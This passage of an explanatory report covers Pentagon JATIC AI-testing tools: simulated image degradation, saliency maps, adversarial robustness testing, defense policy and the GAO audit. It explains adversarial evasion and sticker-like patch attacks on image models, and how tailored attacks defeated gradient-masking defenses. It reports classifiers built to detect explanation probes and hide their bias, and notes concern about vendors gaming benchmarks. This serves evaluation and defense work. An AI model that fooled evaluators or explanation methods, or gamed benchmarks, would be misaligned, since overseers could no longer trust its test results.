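RichardWebster and Veenhuis ran a second test with up to 275 simulated water droplets on the lens. The resulting curve was noisier because the droplets' position mattered as well as their number, and the presenters recommend repeating the test with several random placements. Kitware also used NRTK on operational data for a March 2026 talk on maritime detectors, but the session was restricted and the public abstract in Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) gives no results.

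#### Comparisons with real images

Kitware reports in NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, last updated in February 2026, that it has verified that the code is correct and reproducible, but that the comparison with real degraded imagery was still "in progress". It describes the tests as "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for certification or precise predictions of performance. NRTK is also limited because it applies effects one after another, while in a real camera they interact. Kitware planned to compare simulated and real long-range video of people in March 2026, but no results are public.

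The sensor model, pyBSM, has a longer record, and its developers cite a 2018 validation paper by LeMaster and colleagues. Even if the simulated blur is realistic, testers still need to know whether a detector loses as much accuracy on simulated images as on real ones.

The most direct evidence on that question comes from outside JATIC. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained all the models on ordinary street photographs, then compared the models' scores on 15 kinds of synthetic corruption with those on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

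| Synthetic test | Real conditions | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the synthetic test predicted the real ones perfectly along a straight line. Squaring the low correlation for fog shows that synthetic fog accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation between models in real fog, and pictures of frost were a better predictor. The high correlation for snow means only that the same models tend to do well on both tests; real snow could still reduce every model's accuracy more than synthetic snow does. NRTK's haze tool uses different code, so these numbers don't transfer directly. But its default haze, which uses no depth map, is at least as crude as the fog in this experiment, so I expect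 similar problems.

Camera blur is easier to imitate. The Sentinel-2 satellites record almost the same band of near-infrared light at two resolutions, 10 and 20 meters. *RSPDBench* (2026) blurred and shrank the sharper images and compared them with the coarser ones. The median correlation was between 0.957 and 0.992 without the blur and between 0.993 and 0.998 with it, so most of the agreement comes from the two images showing the same scene.

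Real severity curves may also be less regular than the one for haze. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three ship detectors on 47 satellite scenes with more than 24,000 labeled ships. When each pixel covered two meters of ground instead of one, average precision fell by a mean of 6.7 percentage points for one detector and 5.0 for another. As blur increased at the one-meter setting, one detector's score fell from 0.412 to 0.332, rose to 0.348 and fell again to 0.327. Random variation may explain the rise, because the researchers trained each detector only once per setting. Severe blur and noise together lowered scores more than either alone, so testing one fault at a time can make a detector look too robust. The researchers also retrained the detectors for every setting, so scores would probably fall further for a fixed model trained only on clean images, which is the usual subject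 of an NRTK test.

Generative AI offers another way to add weather. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) edited 40 clear-day driving photographs and had three AI models judge the results. The judges accepted images from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based library. Kitware is exploring generative methods for NRTK too. Their drawback is that a tester can't specify an exact condition, such as 5 kilometers of visibility. Realistic appearance is also a doubtful criterion, since the synthetic snow that Agnihotri and colleagues used looked unrealistic to people but still had the highest correlation.

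Kitware also suggests using NRTK to produce training data. However, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained only on synthetic fog did not convincingly beat detectors trained on clear-weather data when both were tested on real fog.

### XAITK: which parts of the image matter

According to Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022), DARPA's Explainable AI program funded research into making models' decisions understandable to people, and Kitware led the creation of the resulting toolkit. The toolkit's saliency library alters an image many times, collects the model's outputs and builds a heatmap from them. Because the library treats the model as a black box, testers can use it on a vendor's model without seeing the model's inner workings.

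A widely used method of this kind is RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko published in 2018. It covers random parts of the image, records the model's score each time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those with high scores:

S(x) = Σ sᵢ × Mᵢ(x) / (N × p)

Here N is the number of masks and sᵢ is the model's score with mask i. Mᵢ(x) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel x visible and 0 if it covers it, and p is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible.

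Suppose a tester divides a picture of a truck into quarters A, B, C and D, and uses four masks that each leave two quarters visible.

| Visible quarters | Score for "truck" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and D | 0.2 |
| C and D | 0.1 |

N × p is 4 × 0.5, or 2. The saliency of A is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. B gets 0.55, C gets 0.45 and D gets 0.15. The truck is evidently in A. But D scores lower than C partly by chance, because no mask showed it together with A. If the tester adds the two missing pairs, and the pair A and D scores 0.8 while the pair B and C scores 0.2, then C and D both come out at 0.37. With too few masks, a saliency map contains patterns that come from the masks and not from the model.

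More masks require more computing because the model runs once for each. The size of the covered squares also matters. Datumaro, another toolkit that includes RISE, defaults to 100 masks and a mask size of 7. If that means a seven-by-seven grid, each cell is about 90 pixels wide on a 640-pixel image. Many vehicles in drone photographs are under 32 pixels wide, so a tester would need a much finer grid to see which part of a vehicle matters.

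A detector returns many boxes, so there is no single score to record. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues solved this in *Black-Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps (D-RISE)* by picking one original detection and measuring how closely the detections on each masked image match it in location and class. If the best match overlaps the original box with an intersection over union of 0.8 and its class scores have a similarity of 0.9, the mask's weight is the product, 0.72. XAITK includes D-RISE.

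The 2018 RISE experiments tested saliency maps by starting with a blurred image and restoring the most salient pixels first. With a good map, the model's score should recover quickly. On a standard image classifier, RISE averaged about 0.73 out of 1, compared with about 0.68 for Grad-CAM, a method that uses the model's internal calculations. The test somewhat favors RISE because RISE also involves scoring partly hidden images.

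#### When saliency maps mislead

Also in 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's learned values with random ones. The model no longer recognized anything, so its saliency maps should have changed completely. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed. They mostly traced the edges in the image, so they looked convincing whatever the model had learned.

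Adebayo's team tested gradient-based methods, not masking. Masking is unlikely to fail in the same way, because its maps depend directly on the model's scores. But a photograph with large parts covered is unlike anything in the training data, so the covering itself may affect the scores. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built biased classifiers that detected altered inputs and gave unbiased predictions on them, which hid the bias from two perturbation-based explanation methods. They used tables of personal data, but a vendor could in principle do the same with masked images.

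As a partial remedy, XAITK-Saliency's *Implementations* include a variant of RISE that covers the image with several colors, so a tester can check whether the color affects the result. A better check is to test the explanation directly. If a map suggests that a detector recognizes ships by their wakes, the tester can edit out the wakes and run the detector again. XAITK itself has no known published experiment of this kind, so the evidence supports the underlying methods more than Kitware's version of them.

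### HEART: searching for the worst case

Haze and sensor noise don't aim at a model's weak points, but an attacker does. HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, runs evasion attacks, which confront a model with adversarial examples. The basic problem is to find the worst change within a limit:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, f is the model and L measures its error. The change to pixel i is δᵢ, and no pixel may change by more than ε.

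A simple model shows why a deliberate attack differs from random noise. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results, and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 brightness levels typically moves the total by about 0.8, because the changes mostly cancel out. An attacker who matches the direction of each change to the sign of the pixel's weight moves the total by 80. A model can therefore pass a noise test and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

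Real models are more complicated, so attack software has to search for changes that work. If it has access to the model's internals, it can calculate which small change to each pixel would increase the error, take a step in that direction, trim the result back to the limit and repeat. Without access, it can try many changes and learn from the outputs. Patch attacks alter a small area of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel there can change. HEART's glossary includes one called GRAPHITE, which designs patches that could be applied as stickers and still work when the viewpoint and lighting change.

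#### What HEART adds

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes IBM's parent library, which includes common interfaces to the main machine-learning frameworks, attacks, defenses and ways to detect tampering. The toolbox now also covers poisoned training data and attempts to copy a model or extract private information from it.

HEART gives defense testers a smaller selection of attacks, sorted by whether someone could carry them out physically, the type of change they make, and how much access to the model they need. Its developers have added MAITE compatibility, metadata for checking the quality of an assessment, guides based on testers' experience, and a graphical interface for people who write little code. These additions make attacks easier to run and document but don't make them stronger.

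Armory came out of DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program, which funded defenses against such attacks and ways to evaluate them. Armory lets researchers run many combinations of attack and defense under the same conditions. MIT's rAI Toolbox is more of a research kit that lets developers use PyTorch to write their own searches for harmful changes.

#### Why passing known attacks proves little

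A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because its search was poor. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly and one attack makes it misclassify 40 of them. At most 60 percent of the images are safe. If a second attack succeeds on 35 images, 20 of them new, the maximum falls to 40 percent. A third attack could lower it again, and the tester can't tell from the first two results how far it will fall.

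Defenses have often failed for this reason. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defenses and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Standard attacks failed because they could not use the gradients to find harmful changes, although such changes still existed. With attacks designed for each defense, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Testers should therefore adapt their attacks to the model's defenses, and report the limit on changes and how much the attack searched along with the score.

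HEART has no known published evaluation from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how often its selection of attacks misses weaknesses that a specialist would find. Researchers could measure this by giving HEART and an experienced attack team the same defended models and comparing how many images each can alter to cause errors.

The parent library also includes certification methods, which can prove that no change within a given limit will alter the model's answer. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than surviving a list of attacks, but it applies only within that limit. For example, a certificate for changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel does not cover a sticker that turns a hundred pixels black.

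## Audits and signs of use: JATIC in Pentagon AI policy

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out how the department would apply them in six priority areas, including governance and the workforce, under the name "Responsible AI". A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". This history comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress. One aim of the lines of effort was to develop tools for applying the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. JATIC fits that aim, but it is unclear whether any of the lines names it.

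### What JATIC can show about the principles

| Principle | What it requires, in brief | Evidence JATIC's tools can supply | What needs other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise judgment and remain accountable | Very little | Whether operators question the system's output and know who is in charge |
| Equitable | The department takes steps to minimize unintended bias | Checks for bias in datasets; separate scores for each class or condition | Whether errors in real use harm some groups more than others |
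| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods | Repeatable tests; saliency maps | Whether the vendor kept good records and operators understand the system |
| Reliable | The AI has defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in them | Accuracy, robustness to haze and attacks, signs of drift | Performance with real sensors, networks and crews |
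| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off | Warnings that incoming data has changed | Whether alarms and shutdown controls work in time |

The fit is closest for reliability, but even there the evidence covers only the model. The CDAO warns in its testing frameworks that a model may behave very differently in real use than in a laboratory. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which summarizes the frameworks, the CDAO also considers simulation not yet ready for testing AI under mission conditions. This is a reason to be cautious about NRTK's simulated weather.

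Saliency maps are weaker evidence of traceability than they might seem. The CDAO recommends measuring how explanations affect operators' decisions and the mission, but notes that no off-the-shelf measure exists. Suppose analysts review 100 correct detections and 100 false ones. Without saliency maps, they accept 90 of the correct detections and 30 of the false ones, so they make the right decision 160 times out of 200. With the maps, they accept 95 of the correct detections and 45 of the false ones, so they are right only 150 times. In this example, the maps make analysts more trusting and less accurate, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

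### Whether programs must use JATIC

No known rule requires a program to use JATIC. In April 2024, the CDAO issued four frameworks that advise testers on what to include in a test strategy, one each for models, systems integration, human use and operations. The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, part of an online guide to preparing for AI, lists JATIC and the frameworks under "Resources and Links" without requiring the use of either.

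The February 2025 guidebook is also advice, written for government teams that test systems during development. Tools like JATIC's are clearly suited to the testing it recommends. It advises teams to finish testing an AI component by itself, including with operationally realistic data, before integrating it into a larger system, and to test it again if they later retrain it. A program could follow this advice with JATIC, a commercial product or its own code.

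A binding rule would more likely appear in DoDM 5000.101, the department's manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but even that manual probably wouldn't require a Python library for testing a model by itself, because it covers tests of complete systems under realistic conditions. Contracts could also require JATIC for a particular program, though their terms are often not public.

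### Evidence of use

Adoption figures for JATIC are not public, and no known source names a military program that has used the tools to decide whether to field a model. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* lists defense programs, research laboratories, industry and academia as JATIC's intended users, but does not identify actual users. The same page reports more than 17,000 users for GAMECHANGER, a search tool for policy documents, but gives no number for JATIC. The missing number does not show that JATIC has failed, because a specialist testing library would have far fewer users than a document search tool even if every relevant program had adopted it.

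The department has models that JATIC could test. Its Maven project, which began in 2017, uses such models to find and identify objects in images and video. No public source shows that Maven's testers use JATIC.

MetroStar, one of the contractors, credits JATIC with significantly improving the safety, efficiency and effectiveness of military operations, but gives no figures. A testing library could have that effect only indirectly, for example if a program rejected or repaired a model because of a test result, and MetroStar gives no such case. Kitware's March 2026 talk about using NRTK on operational maritime data is a better sign of practical use, but it comes from the tool's developer.

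The one known attempt to get an outside opinion came in October 2023, when MITRE's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) Joint AI Test Infrastructure* offered teams of two to four graduate students a project evaluating the tools' usability, relevance, consistency and integration with other software. The students could test their own computer-vision models. No results are known, and it is unclear whether any team took up the offer.

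The CDAO could resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort. It gave government testers access through a restricted code repository, so it could publish the number of active accounts and the organizations they belong to. Descriptions of tests in which JATIC changed a decision would be even more informative.

### A new chain of command and a new strategy

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the JAIC, said people in the military would clearly take such a move to mean "This isn't a priority." Supporters expected closer links between AI research and military use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

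The move could help or hurt JATIC. The under secretary already helped pay for MAITE and oversees the office that wrote the 2025 guidebook, so the tools are now closer to the people who advise testers. But the CDAO may have less influence over the military services, whose programs would have to adopt the tools. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly found that this "impeded its influence", and Congress later made the DIU's director report directly to the secretary of defense.

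A larger change came on 9 January 2026. In an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the CDAO to make the latest AI models available to the force within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

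Hegseth called for the removal of "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, and certification. This could mean removing obstacles to testing or treating testing as an obstacle. The second reading is more likely because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Defense One (2026) reported that "responsible AI" and ethical considerations were among the blockers, but Hegseth did not put them on that list.

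Hegseth redefined Responsible AI in a separate part of the strategy. Under the 2020 principles, the term included bias, reliability and human control. He instead stressed that models should give "objectively truthful" answers without ideological tuning, and that suppliers' usage policies should not limit lawful military uses. He ordered the CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days and to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. These demands mostly concern chatbots and other language models. JATIC contributes little to this version of Responsible AI, because a model that detects trucks doesn't give answers that could reflect an ideology.

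The strategy does not mention JATIC, but two of its orders could affect the program. Hegseth wanted usage and mission impact to guide most future funding decisions for AI efforts. If the CDAO applies that standard to testing software, JATIC will need adoption figures, and none are public. He also told program managers to require open interfaces so outside companies can connect their products without the main contractor's help. MAITE would be useful for meeting that requirement.

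### What Congress and the White House require

In December 2025, weeks before the strategy, Congress took a more cautious approach. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the secretary of defense to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team must develop a department-wide framework with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the ethical principles. The Barrier Removal Board has no authority to waive these requirements because they are set by statute.

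Section 1533 is law, but it is unclear whether the department has formed the team or drafted the framework. The framework could matter more to JATIC than any earlier policy. If it sets common testing procedures for image models, the team could adopt JATIC's libraries or let programs use any tool that meets those procedures.

The president added another deadline in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, or until about October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. A separate plan for computing resources should include an AI test range if money is available. The memorandum doesn't mention JATIC, and no public version of the testing methods is known.

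### The GAO audit

GAO's audit, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department carries out Responsible AI and did not assess JATIC's software. JATIC does not appear in GAO's description of the CDAO divisions responsible for this work or in press accounts of the findings.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, about one AI use each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the case summaries were current through March 2026. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher. GAO warned against generalizing from the ten cases, which are less than 3 percent of those reported.

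The answers still show gaps in basic testing and oversight:

- Four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI priority areas.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment. The other three did not know.
- Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to do so.

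Two complaints are especially relevant to JATIC, although neither respondent is known to have had its tools in mind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment. MetroStar's plan to get its test platform accredited at Impact Level 5 would not solve this problem, because that level covers only unclassified data. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. JATIC can measure a closed model's performance but can't reveal what the company trained the model on.

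The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also short of staff, with three of its ten authorized posts filled as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports this figure. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven posts during the office's restructuring. The figure does not cover JATIC's staff, since OpenTeams names a different division as the program's manager. In April 2026, four years after the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

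The department's council for coordinating Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Air Force officials setting up their own oversight during that time had trouble getting practices from other parts of the department. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations, which remained open in October.

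### MYSTIC DEPOT and the gap in testing language models

Much of the department's new AI is outside JATIC's scope. Three of the seven leading projects in Hegseth's strategy concern AI agents or general-purpose models for the department's three million personnel. MAITE's protocols cover image classification and object detection, where an annotator can supply the right answer in advance. A language model asked to plan a supply movement could give many different good answers, so testers need expert reviewers or detailed scoring rules. They also need to run the same request several times because the answers vary.

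Agents are harder to test because they take a series of actions, such as searching a database and then sending an order. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of completing each step correctly, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Testers also have to check what the agent changed along the way, because it could produce a correct report after deleting a file it should have left alone.

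The department's guidance has been slow to cover these systems, and the 2025 guidebook left the special problems of generative AI to later editions. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports finding 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models for 2025, up from 54 for 2022. Only about 2 percent concerned defense. The search covered a public archive of research papers, so it would have missed classified work. CSIS also wants to build its own set of defense benchmarks, which gives it an interest in finding a gap.

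On 11 March 2026 the DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system to test any vendor's AI. The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, consists of a test harness and a method for building benchmarks that suit government missions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*.

| | JATIC | MYSTIC DEPOT |
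|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Models that classify images or find objects | Any AI system, including agents |
| Human performance | Outside its scope | Compares people alone, AI alone and both together |
| Attacks | Altered images | Harmful prompts and other attack patterns |
| Difficult conditions | Haze, blur and sensor noise | Operational stress and poor network connections |
| Benchmarks | Testers supply their own data and pass marks | Vendors supply a method for creating mission benchmarks |
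| Source of the software | Mostly open-source libraries from several developers | Proposals from commercial vendors |

The human comparison could change a buying decision. Suppose analysts working alone find 70 of 100 vehicles, a detector finds 80, and analysts using the detector find 75 because they wrongly dismiss some of its detections. JATIC could measure only the detector's score of 80. MYSTIC DEPOT's testers would also learn that analysts using the detector do worse than the detector alone, and could look for a better display or better training.

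The DIU wanted the harness to work on unclassified, classified and disconnected networks. It also asked for fairness, with "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). Vendors had to explain how they would stop developers from gaming the benchmarks and set baseline scores using open models (ExecutiveGov, *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*).

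Companies had until 24 March to respond. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) says in *Open Solicitations* that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant late May to late June. No award was publicly known by early December 2026. The DIU may have made one without announcing it, or the project may be late. Press coverage of the solicitation does not mention JATIC, so there is no evidence that MYSTIC DEPOT builds on it.

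### Shared tools or separate ones

The CDAO argues that common tools and standards make testing faster and more rigorous, and that program offices lack the expertise and central investment to manage alone. Kitware adds that when programs build their own tools, they have little assurance that the software is mature or will work together. The problem is real, though Kitware profits from JATIC. MAITE's scoring example has three boxes, with overlaps of 0.67, 1.00 and 0.37. One program might count a match at 0.5 and report that the detector found two of three objects, while another might require 0.7 and report one of three. An official who compared the two reports could conclude that the first program had a much better detector, even though both had tested the same one.

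Outside researchers make a similar case for language models and agents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies wants military organizations, laboratories and vendors to agree on evaluation criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a benchmarking hub led by the CDAO and the DIU, because the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks.

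Hegseth prefers competition between small teams to central planning because, he argues, this is how commercial AI advances so quickly. He was writing about military AI in general, but the argument also applies to testing tools, which become outdated when the models change. The June presidential memorandum favors adapting commercial or open-source technology, but allows agencies to develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. JATIC's open-source libraries are compatible with that policy. A government-run platform such as RAVEN would be harder to justify if a commercial one met the same needs.

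The case for program-specific tests comes partly from the CDAO's experience. Its testers learned that a program's first metrics "will not be the correct metrics for the system" and that teams must keep revising them. A ship's crew may worry most about missing a small boat, while an analyst searching thousands of satellite images may worry more about false alarms, so no shared score can settle which error matters more for both.

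These arguments support sharing data formats and scoring code, where differences between programs mostly cause confusion, and letting each program set test data and pass marks to suit its mission. The department could apply this division to MYSTIC DEPOT by requiring its harness to accept models and metrics that follow MAITE, so that programs would not have to wrap their image models twice. No such requirement appears in press accounts of the solicitation.
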